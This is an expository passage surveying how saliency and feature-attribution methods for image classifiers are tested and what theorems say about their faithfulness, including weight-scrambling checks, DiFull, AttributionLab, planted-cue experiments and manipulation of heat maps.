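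In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the scrambling test disagrees with perturbation tests. In each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked as most important with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients. When they scrambled the model's weights instead, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

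Part of the reason is that the scrambling test rewards noise. A common way to compare two maps, $A$ and $B$, is the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, a covariance of 0.8 gives a similarity of 0.80, while unrelated maps give 0.005. So an explanation method that returned new random values every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods look sensitive to the weights.

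Scrambling the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. In a ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. A faithful map should then barely change, but this would count against it in the test.

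Even without skip connections, the most active units usually keep their influence when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues show that if one group of units is at least $K$ times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most $\arctan(1/K)/\pi$. For $K = 10$ this is about 3%.

They conclude that the scrambling test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Researchers still use the test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures how much the maps of a new kind of transformer change as its layers are scrambled.

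If scrambling changed which pixels the output depends on, a faithful method must pass the test. A method that fails gives the same map to two networks that use different pixels, so at least one of those maps is wrong. But unfaithful methods can also pass. Random values pass, and so does a faithful map with its ranking reversed, because it changes whenever the original does.

### Cutting connections in a grid of pictures

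A stricter test needs pixels whose correct importance is known to be zero. To create them, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built on an existing test called the grid pointing game. The game places four photographs of different categories in a 2-by-2 grid and measures the share of a map's positive importance that falls on the photograph of the explained class. A map that spreads importance evenly scores 1/4.

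In the original game, an accurate map can get a low score. If the grid has one breed of dog at the top left and another at the bottom right, the network may use features of the second dog as evidence for the first breed. Rao and colleagues' version, DiFull, prevents this by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classifier head, so that no photograph can affect another's class score. Any importance assigned outside the photograph whose class is being explained is then an error. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same category at the top left and bottom right, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

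They made 2,000 maps per method, using photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Their first study used VGG11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the work to larger networks and to LRP. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, gradient-times-input and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated category, although only one could affect the score.

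The formula for Grad-CAM explains this error. Suppose, for simplicity, that each photograph covers one cell of the last layer, and that a channel responding to dogs has an activity of 4 at the top left and bottom right. Only the top left cell is connected to the class score, with a derivative of 0.8. The average derivative is 0.2, and Grad-CAM applies this weight to the whole channel:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

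Half of the map's brightness is on a dog that the network could not have used. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps each cell's derivative separate, doesn't produce this error.

RISE also did poorly. Its maps located the right photograph for around half of the grids and were noisy for the rest. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the random masks, which give a pixel in the wrong photograph credit whenever it shares a mask with important pixels in the right one. RISE's use of average scores also contributes. If the class score averages 0.4 over all masks, a pixel that has no effect gets about 0.4 instead of zero. This constant doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, which may be why RISE did so well on deletion and insertion.

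The gradient methods can hardly fail DiFull, because the derivative of the score with respect to a disconnected photograph's pixels is exactly zero. A map with random values on the right photograph and zero everywhere else would also get full marks. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't test whether importance is correctly distributed within the right photograph. They also warn that LRP's good result depends on how the network is written down. One could construct a network that computes the same outputs but in which LRP would assign importance to the disconnected photographs.

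### A network with hand-set weights

To know the correct importance of every pixel, a researcher has to know the model's whole calculation. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that designing the data is not enough, using a training set of two pictures. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other has a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on them was 100% accurate. It was still 100% accurate when shown only the shapes near the edge, but 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when shown only those in the centre. The designers had meant both shapes in each picture to matter, but the network used only the one near the edge.

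Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network looks at a picture containing patches of four colours on a dark grey background and reports which colour has the most pixels. It is a convolutional network made of standard parts. To recognise a whole number $N$, it uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ in two steps:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr).$$

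The first function returns 1 for whole numbers greater than $i$ and 0 for the others. For $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$. To recognise a colour, the network checks the red, green and blue values this way and requires all three to match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Each pixel of the winning colour therefore contributes equally in its favour, each pixel of another patch colour equally against it, and the background contributes nothing.

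They scored each map by its $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's importance that lies on the relevant pixels, and recall is high if all the relevant pixels get high values. The pass mark was 0.5, which is lenient, since a map with a recall of 0.8 passes even if 60% of its importance lies on irrelevant pixels.

| Method | Setting | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
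| LIME | Superpixels from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fails |
| LIME | Superpixels from Quick-Shift | Passes, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Segments from SAM, a large trained segmentation network | Passes, also at 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black as reference or replacement | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | True background colour | Pass |
| Deep SHAP | Signs ignored | Passes |
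| Deep SHAP | Only positive or only negative importance | Fails |
| Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation | Only positive importance, smoothed answer | Pass |

The failures of Integrated Gradients and occlusion are striking because black, at 0 on a scale of 0 to 255, looks almost identical to the true background, at 20. But the network was not built to handle black, and Zhang and colleagues had added channels that respond unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, to imitate what may happen when a trained network sees unusual input. Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so a user could not have learned from it which pixels counted against the answer.

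The same network can also be used to check the perturbation tests, because the correct map is known. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by $F_1$ and again by their insertion and deletion scores. They report rank correlations with the $F_1$ ranking of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, which rose to 0.42 and 0.61 when they removed the unpredictable channels. The rankings in their appendix imply different values of −0.36 and −0.19 with those channels, and 0.76 and 0.67 without them. The two comparisons also use different sets of relevant pixels, so the exact figures are doubtful. In both sets of figures, however, the perturbation tests do worse when the network reacts unpredictably to the replacement colour, as critics of deletion had suspected.

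### Planting a cue in the training pictures

Testers can use an ordinary trained network if they plant a cue in the pictures. One approach is to put two objects in every picture and let only one determine the label. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The correct explanation for a picture therefore depended on the network, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the examples shown.

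They did the same with pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five categories that determined the label, such as espresso and banana, and the other from a group that didn't, such as baboon and payphone. After retraining, a ResNet-18 was right about 77% of the time, and in the examples its maps gave positive importance only to the photograph that determined the label. Before retraining, the maps highlighted both. This result is useful because a method that only finds objects would fail the test. But the tester doesn't know which parts of the photograph matter.

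The tester in these experiments also knows what to look for, which someone checking a real classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more realistic case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on pictures with artificial cues added and confirmed that the networks relied on those cues. They then tested heat maps, explanations based on named concepts, and rankings of training pictures by their influence.

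All three kinds were ineffective when the user didn't know what the cue was. They did particularly badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map might correctly highlight the background, but it would not show that the network relied on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which heat maps suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

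*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It compares the explanations of networks that use a planted shortcut with those of networks that don't. If the two sets differ, they contain information about the shortcut. But a user without a clean network for comparison could miss the shortcut even if the maps contain information about it.

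### From constructed networks to ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method fails on their hand-built network, where the right explanation is known, it can't be trusted to work on every network. They also argue that passing doesn't show that a method will work elsewhere. This is a sound way to test general claims, because a method that its inventors recommend for any convolutional network should work on a simple one that counts colours.

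It is less clear that such a failure predicts trouble with a particular trained network. A detector in AttributionLab responds to exactly one colour value and ignores the next, whereas one would expect a trained classifier to respond much more gradually. The black reference may therefore do more harm in AttributionLab than in practice. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one and that they didn't cover transformers.

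Zhang and colleagues' results show that success on one constructed network doesn't guarantee success on another. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which adds noise inside a network to find the image regions the network needs, came second of eight methods on the colour-counting network. On another hand-built network, which counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, IBA beat only random and constant maps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's objective suits classification better than this kind of arithmetic.

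The methods were also applied to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet to see whether the findings carry over. With segments from SAM, LIME's maps were less noisy and agreed better with human perception, but this shows only that they were more plausible.

DiFull is closer to normal use, since it keeps the trained weights and changes only the connections. Rao and colleagues found similar trends across seven networks, and similar results when they cut only some of the connections. Still, a good DiFull score doesn't predict a good score on the connected grid. There, the pixel-level gradient maps that had been almost perfect on DiFull put nearly as much positive importance outside the right photograph as inside it. Because the correct answer is no longer known once the connections are restored, this could mean either that the maps are bad or that the network actually uses the other photographs.

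The network's architecture also affects the results. Blurring the maps from gradient-times-input greatly improved their scores on the connected grid for VGG19 but not for ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside a network, and found that adding it to a VGG network removed the benefit of blurring. A method tested on one trained network may therefore need to be tested again on another.

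### A proposed corner-mark test for Caltech-101

Some minaret pictures in Caltech-101 already have filled corners, which suggests a way to plant a cue in the dataset. The test described here is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The tester would train two copies of the same network on 30 pictures per category. For the "mark network", the tester would paste a small patterned square into the top left corner of all 30 flamingo pictures and no others. For the "control network", the tester would paste the same square into 30 pictures drawn at random from all categories, so that it appears equally often but doesn't help predict the label.

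Before making any heat maps, the tester has to check that the mark network learned the planted cue, because a network can fail to learn one. The tester pastes the square into test pictures of pianos and watches and records the change in the flamingo logit, which should rise clearly in the mark network and hardly move in the control network. Flamingo pictures alone are not enough for this check, because the bird might be sufficient by itself, and then removing the square would change nothing even if the network had learned the cue.

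The tester then explains both networks' flamingo logits for the marked piano pictures. If the square is 20 by 20 pixels, a uniform map would put less than 1% of its brightness there. Grad-CAM's cells are almost as large as the square, so the tester should also count brightness in a margin around it, using the same margin for every method.

| Brightness at the mark: mark network | Brightness at the mark: control network | Reading |
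|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | Counts for the method |
| 1% | 1% | Counts against it: the map misses a cue the network uses |
| 60% | 60% | Counts against it: the map highlights the square whether or not the network uses it |

An edge detector would probably produce the last row, and a centred rectangle would produce zeros in both columns. The tester should repeat the experiment with other corners, categories and random starting weights, so that a method can't succeed just because it favours one corner. Training more networks with the square in only some of the flamingo pictures would also help. If the square then raises the logit less, a good method should show less brightness there.

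A method that gets the first result can find a small, visible cue in this kind of network. The tester could then show the maps to people who haven't been told about the square, to find out whether the method helps them. A harder version would replace the square with a slight blur across the background of every flamingo picture.

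## What can be proved about explanations and their tests

Tests that use constructed networks or planted cues check an explanation method on one network at a time. A proof can cover every network of a given kind, but it requires an exact definition of what a faithful heat map must show.

### One classifier, three correct maps

The headlight example from the first section shows why that is hard to state. The classifier outputs 1 if either headlight is on and 0 if both are dark. Each headlight has a Shapley value of one half, but other measures of a headlight's importance can give different values.

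| Question | Left headlight | Right headlight |
|---|---|---|
| Both are on. How much does the score fall if only this one goes dark? | 0 | 0 |
| Both are dark. How much does the score rise if only this one comes on? | 1 | 1 |
| How much does this one add on average over both orders? | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows are correct. An engineer needs the zeros to find out whether the classifier can cope with a broken headlight, and the ones to find out whether a single headlight is enough. Whether a map of this classifier is faithful therefore depends on which question it is supposed to answer.

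The same is true of the tests. Suppose the picture also has a number plate, which the classifier ignores, and a map ranks the left headlight first, the plate second and the right headlight last. Restoring the parts in that order to a dark picture gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. A map that ranks both headlights first gives the same scores, so an insertion test can't separate the two maps. Deleting the parts gives 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the first map and 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the second. The areas under these deletion curves are 0.83 and 0.50, and lower is better, so the map that marks both headlights does much better on a deletion test.

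*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes eight explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and the plain gradient, as versions of one procedure. Each approximates the classifier with a simpler function in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error of the approximation. Two methods can therefore disagree about an image even when each approximates the classifier well by its own measure of error in its own neighbourhood.

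### A definition that only the gradient meets

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) formalized one question, the effect of small changes, in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. Let $C(x)$ be the probability of a class and $s_i$ the importance value of feature $i$.

Their definition of qualitative faithfulness requires that if $s_i$ is positive, there must be some distance within which raising feature $i$ raises the probability and lowering it lowers the probability. If $s_i$ is negative, the reverse must hold. The distance can differ between inputs, because the effect of a feature can change direction. Their example is a detector of unusual measurements, $C(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x^2})$. At $x = -0.5$ the output is 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising $x$ to 1 increases it to 0.73. A negative value at $x = -0.5$ therefore gives the correct direction of change only for small increases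 in $x$.

Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is qualitatively faithful for every differentiable classifier, and that no other qualitatively faithful method can give a feature the opposite sign to the gradient's. But the definition places no condition on features with an attribution of zero, so even a map that is zero everywhere passes. A stronger version allows a zero only if small changes to the feature do not affect the output. No method can satisfy that version for the detector at $x = 0$, where the output rises in both directions.

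Quantitative faithfulness concerns the sizes of the values. For a small change $h$ to the input, they have to satisfy

$$C(x+h) = C(x) + \sum_i h_i s_i + e(h), \qquad \lim_{h \to 0}\frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} = 0,$$

so the error $e(h)$ must shrink faster than the change itself. Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is the only method that meets this condition. The proof is short, because the condition is the textbook definition of a derivative. They acknowledge that one could measure a feature's impact in other ways, and another measure could single out another method.

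By these definitions, the gradient's zeros for the two headlights are perfectly faithful, even though they don't show where the score came from.

The result assumes a differentiable classifier and continuous features. Potyka and colleagues don't claim that it settles the question for images, where they attribute the gradient's noisy behaviour to discrete data, such as whole-number pixel values and masks that hide a region completely. Networks built from ReLU units also have points where no derivative exists, although an image will rarely fall exactly on one.

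They also tested the methods on logistic regression, a model whose weights give the direction and order of the features' effects. On three tables of measurements, the average rank correlation with the weights was 1 for the gradient, at least 0.976 for LIME, and between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They conclude that Shapley values can be highly misleading for continuous data. But the weights are the right standard only for questions about small changes. SHAP also depends on how far each feature lies from its reference value. Its ranking can therefore differ from the gradient's and still be correct for what SHAP measures, as in the linear example for c-Eval.

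### The impossibility theorems

Users often want to read SHAP values as if they answered the question about small changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this can fail completely. Their theorems cover every explanation method with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over some reference distribution:

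$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

An explanation method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

Such a method's values can therefore be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, for example whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly.

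An invented example with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. Let $x$ be the brightness of a patch, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the picture have $x = 0.75$. One model is $f(x) = x$. The other needs only two ReLU units:

$$g(x) = 4\max(0,\, x-0.25) - 5\max(0,\, x-0.5).$$

Its output is 0 up to a brightness of 0.25, climbs to 1 at 0.5, and then falls to 0.5 at full brightness.

| | f | g |
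|---|---|---|
| Output at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average output | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value from any complete method | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Someone who sees only the 0.25 has to guess whether brightening the patch raises the output. If they answer "yes" with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1-p$, so their average is 50% whatever rule they use. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same method in the general case. They give a model the desired behaviour near the input, then compensate elsewhere to keep the average the same. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding any function of the other features to both models leaves the value for the patch at 0.25 in both.

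The example also shows why the class of models has to be rich. If the model could only be a straight line, a value of 0.25 at a brightness 0.25 above average would mean a slope of 1, and the guess would always be right.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it correctly shows the effect of a small change, but it predicts the effect of larger ones poorly. At a brightness of 0.25, the gradient of $g$ predicts an output of 1.25, but the actual output is 0.

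Running the model again also avoids the problem, since a single run at 0.80 distinguishes $f$ from $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, because simple repeated runs of the model can then do better than more complicated explanation methods. A tester working with Caltech-101 might ask how often a new background changes the label the network gives a particular minaret picture. With 100 backgrounds drawn at random, the standard error of the estimate is at most five percentage points, however complicated the network is. But testers learn only about what they choose to check, and one who suspects the sky may never test the filled corners.

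### The same prediction with a different map

Other results concern heat maps that change when the prediction doesn't. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made heat maps match targets of their choice by altering photographs so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. In one case, a picture of a dog got the map of a picture of a cat. In another, the map became a line of text stating that someone had manipulated it.

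To find such a picture, they minimise

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $h$ the explanation method, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search protects the output. They tried this on 100 ImageNet pictures for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with a VGG-16 network. Every picture kept its label, and the typical change in the output was around a thousandth.

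A model with two pixels shows how this is possible. Let the output be $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Raising the second pixel by $\pi/100 \approx 0.0314$, about eight of the 255 grey levels, leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient into $(1, -1)$. The second pixel's term always stays between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, but at both points its slope is as steep as the first pixel's.

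Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by the curvature of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly where the surface bends sharply. They replace each ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, and prove that the direction $n$ of the gradient at two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface satisfies

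$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller $\beta$ rounds the kinks more and limits how far the map can change.

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation with a small $\beta$, around 1, which recovered the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker can still target the smoothed method directly, but with less success.

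Potyka and colleagues reply instead that importance values should be stable only where the model itself is stable, because a faithful method has to report the model's abrupt behaviour. In the two-pixel example, both gradients are correct, because brightening the second pixel raises the output at one point and lowers it at the other. Averaging over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the second pixel's value at $x_2 = 0$ from 1 to about 0.01. The averaged value is a better summary of how little the pixel matters over a wider range, but a worse description of the slope at the picture itself. So smoothing makes the map harder to manipulate partly by changing what it measures. The reply is less convincing for LRP, because LRP's values aren't derivatives of the output and a change in them need not match a change in the gradient.

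### Manipulating the network

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network rather than the pictures. They continued training three ImageNet networks with an extra penalty that pushed the heat maps towards a false pattern. With a ResNet-50, they made Grad-CAM highlight the frame of the picture instead of the object. By their threshold, this succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 pictures, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in composite pictures containing both. The swap mostly worked on VGG19 when they targeted LRP, and almost never on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM could be manipulated even though it passes the weight-scrambling test.

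Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network still uses the same evidence, so the new maps might have been faithful to a changed network. Heo and colleagues used AOPC to check this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained so that Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the pixels it had originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the order given by the original maps had almost the same effect on the original and manipulated networks. Removing them in the order given by the manipulated maps did less harm than removing random pixels. This is good evidence that the network still relied on much the same regions and that its new maps were wrong. However, the test covers only one network and one kind of manipulation, and AOPC has the weaknesses described earlier.

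SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could get a convincing false map only by accepting a drop of around ten percentage points in top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five most probable.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a general reason why such manipulation is possible. Real photographs lie on a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel values, and a function defined on the sheet can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives in the directions perpendicular to it. For example, suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same brightness $t$ in every photograph. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ all output $t$ on every photograph, but their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$. The outputs on photographs determine only the sum of the two derivatives, which is 1 for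 all three models.

When the first pixel is blacked out, the three models output $0$, $t$ and $-2t$, so they are different functions and their maps ought to differ. But a camera wouldn't produce the altered picture. If the user cares only about real photographs, the difference between these maps doesn't matter in practice.

### Faithful but uninformative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what a user learns from a faithful explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They point out that an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is useless, yet passes many tests of faithfulness because it depends on the model and is never wrong.

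Their definition starts with the set of models that the user considers possible. The user first discards every model that would have given a different prediction, then every model that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the set left after the second step is less complex than the set left after the first. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can match random labels on a sample of inputs.

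For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, since the prediction and the gradient together identify the model. The gradient isn't informative at all if the model can be any differentiable function with bounded output. The proof works by altering a model in a region around the input that is small enough to contain no other point in the sample. The model can have any gradient within that region, so the gradient doesn't restrict the model's output elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with tiny ripples, like the model in the two-pixel example. SHAP isn't informative if the model can be a decision tree of any size.

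This doesn't contradict Potyka and colleagues, because a gradient can describe exactly how the model responds to tiny changes in one photograph and still give no information about what it does with a different one.

Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative under stronger conditions. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. Explanations are also informative if the provider guarantees that they hold throughout a region around the input. They note that networks trained to resist adversarial changes often have gradients that people can interpret, which fits this result. However, their analysis concerns tabular data.

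They go on to say that explanations of complex black-box models provide no tangible information, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. Training on photographs produces some differentiable functions more easily than others, so the set of plausible networks is smaller than the one in the proof, but nobody knows whether it is small enough for explanations to be informative.

### Ranking features that occur together

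*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) returns to redundancy. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. ("Complete" here means that the ranking always puts one feature above the other. It has nothing to do with the sums in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

Suppose every minaret picture in a training set has both a tower and filled corners. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the tower, and another an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the corners. A faithful ranking puts the tower first for one network and the corners first for the other. A stable ranking puts them in the same order for both, and a complete ranking has no ties. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The paper calls its core proof "a four-line contradiction" and includes a version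 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The computer check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't show that two networks trained on real photographs differ in this way. Someone explaining a single network can also give up stability without much loss. The two networks use different evidence, so a method that ranked the features identically for both would be wrong about one of them.

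### Checking one map

A user without access to the model may be unable to check the explanations a provider supplies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who collect a model's decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. They found that this can take an extremely large number of queries, especially when inputs have many features. The likely reason is that, with many features, an auditor will rarely find two explanations that cover the same inputs and can be compared. By a rough calculation, an explanation that holds only within a tenth of each feature's range covers a hundredth of the possible inputs when there are two features and one ten-billionth when there are ten.

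A tester who can run the network on altered copies of one picture has a much easier task, and the theorems don't rule it out. They show that some model exists for which a method's values mislead, or that the values alone leave too many models possible, but not that the map of a given photograph is misleading. The value of 0.25 correctly gave how far the output exceeded its average for both $f$ and $g$. It was also a good guide to the effect of brightening the patch for $f$. The extra run at 0.80 is enough to tell the user which of the two models they have.
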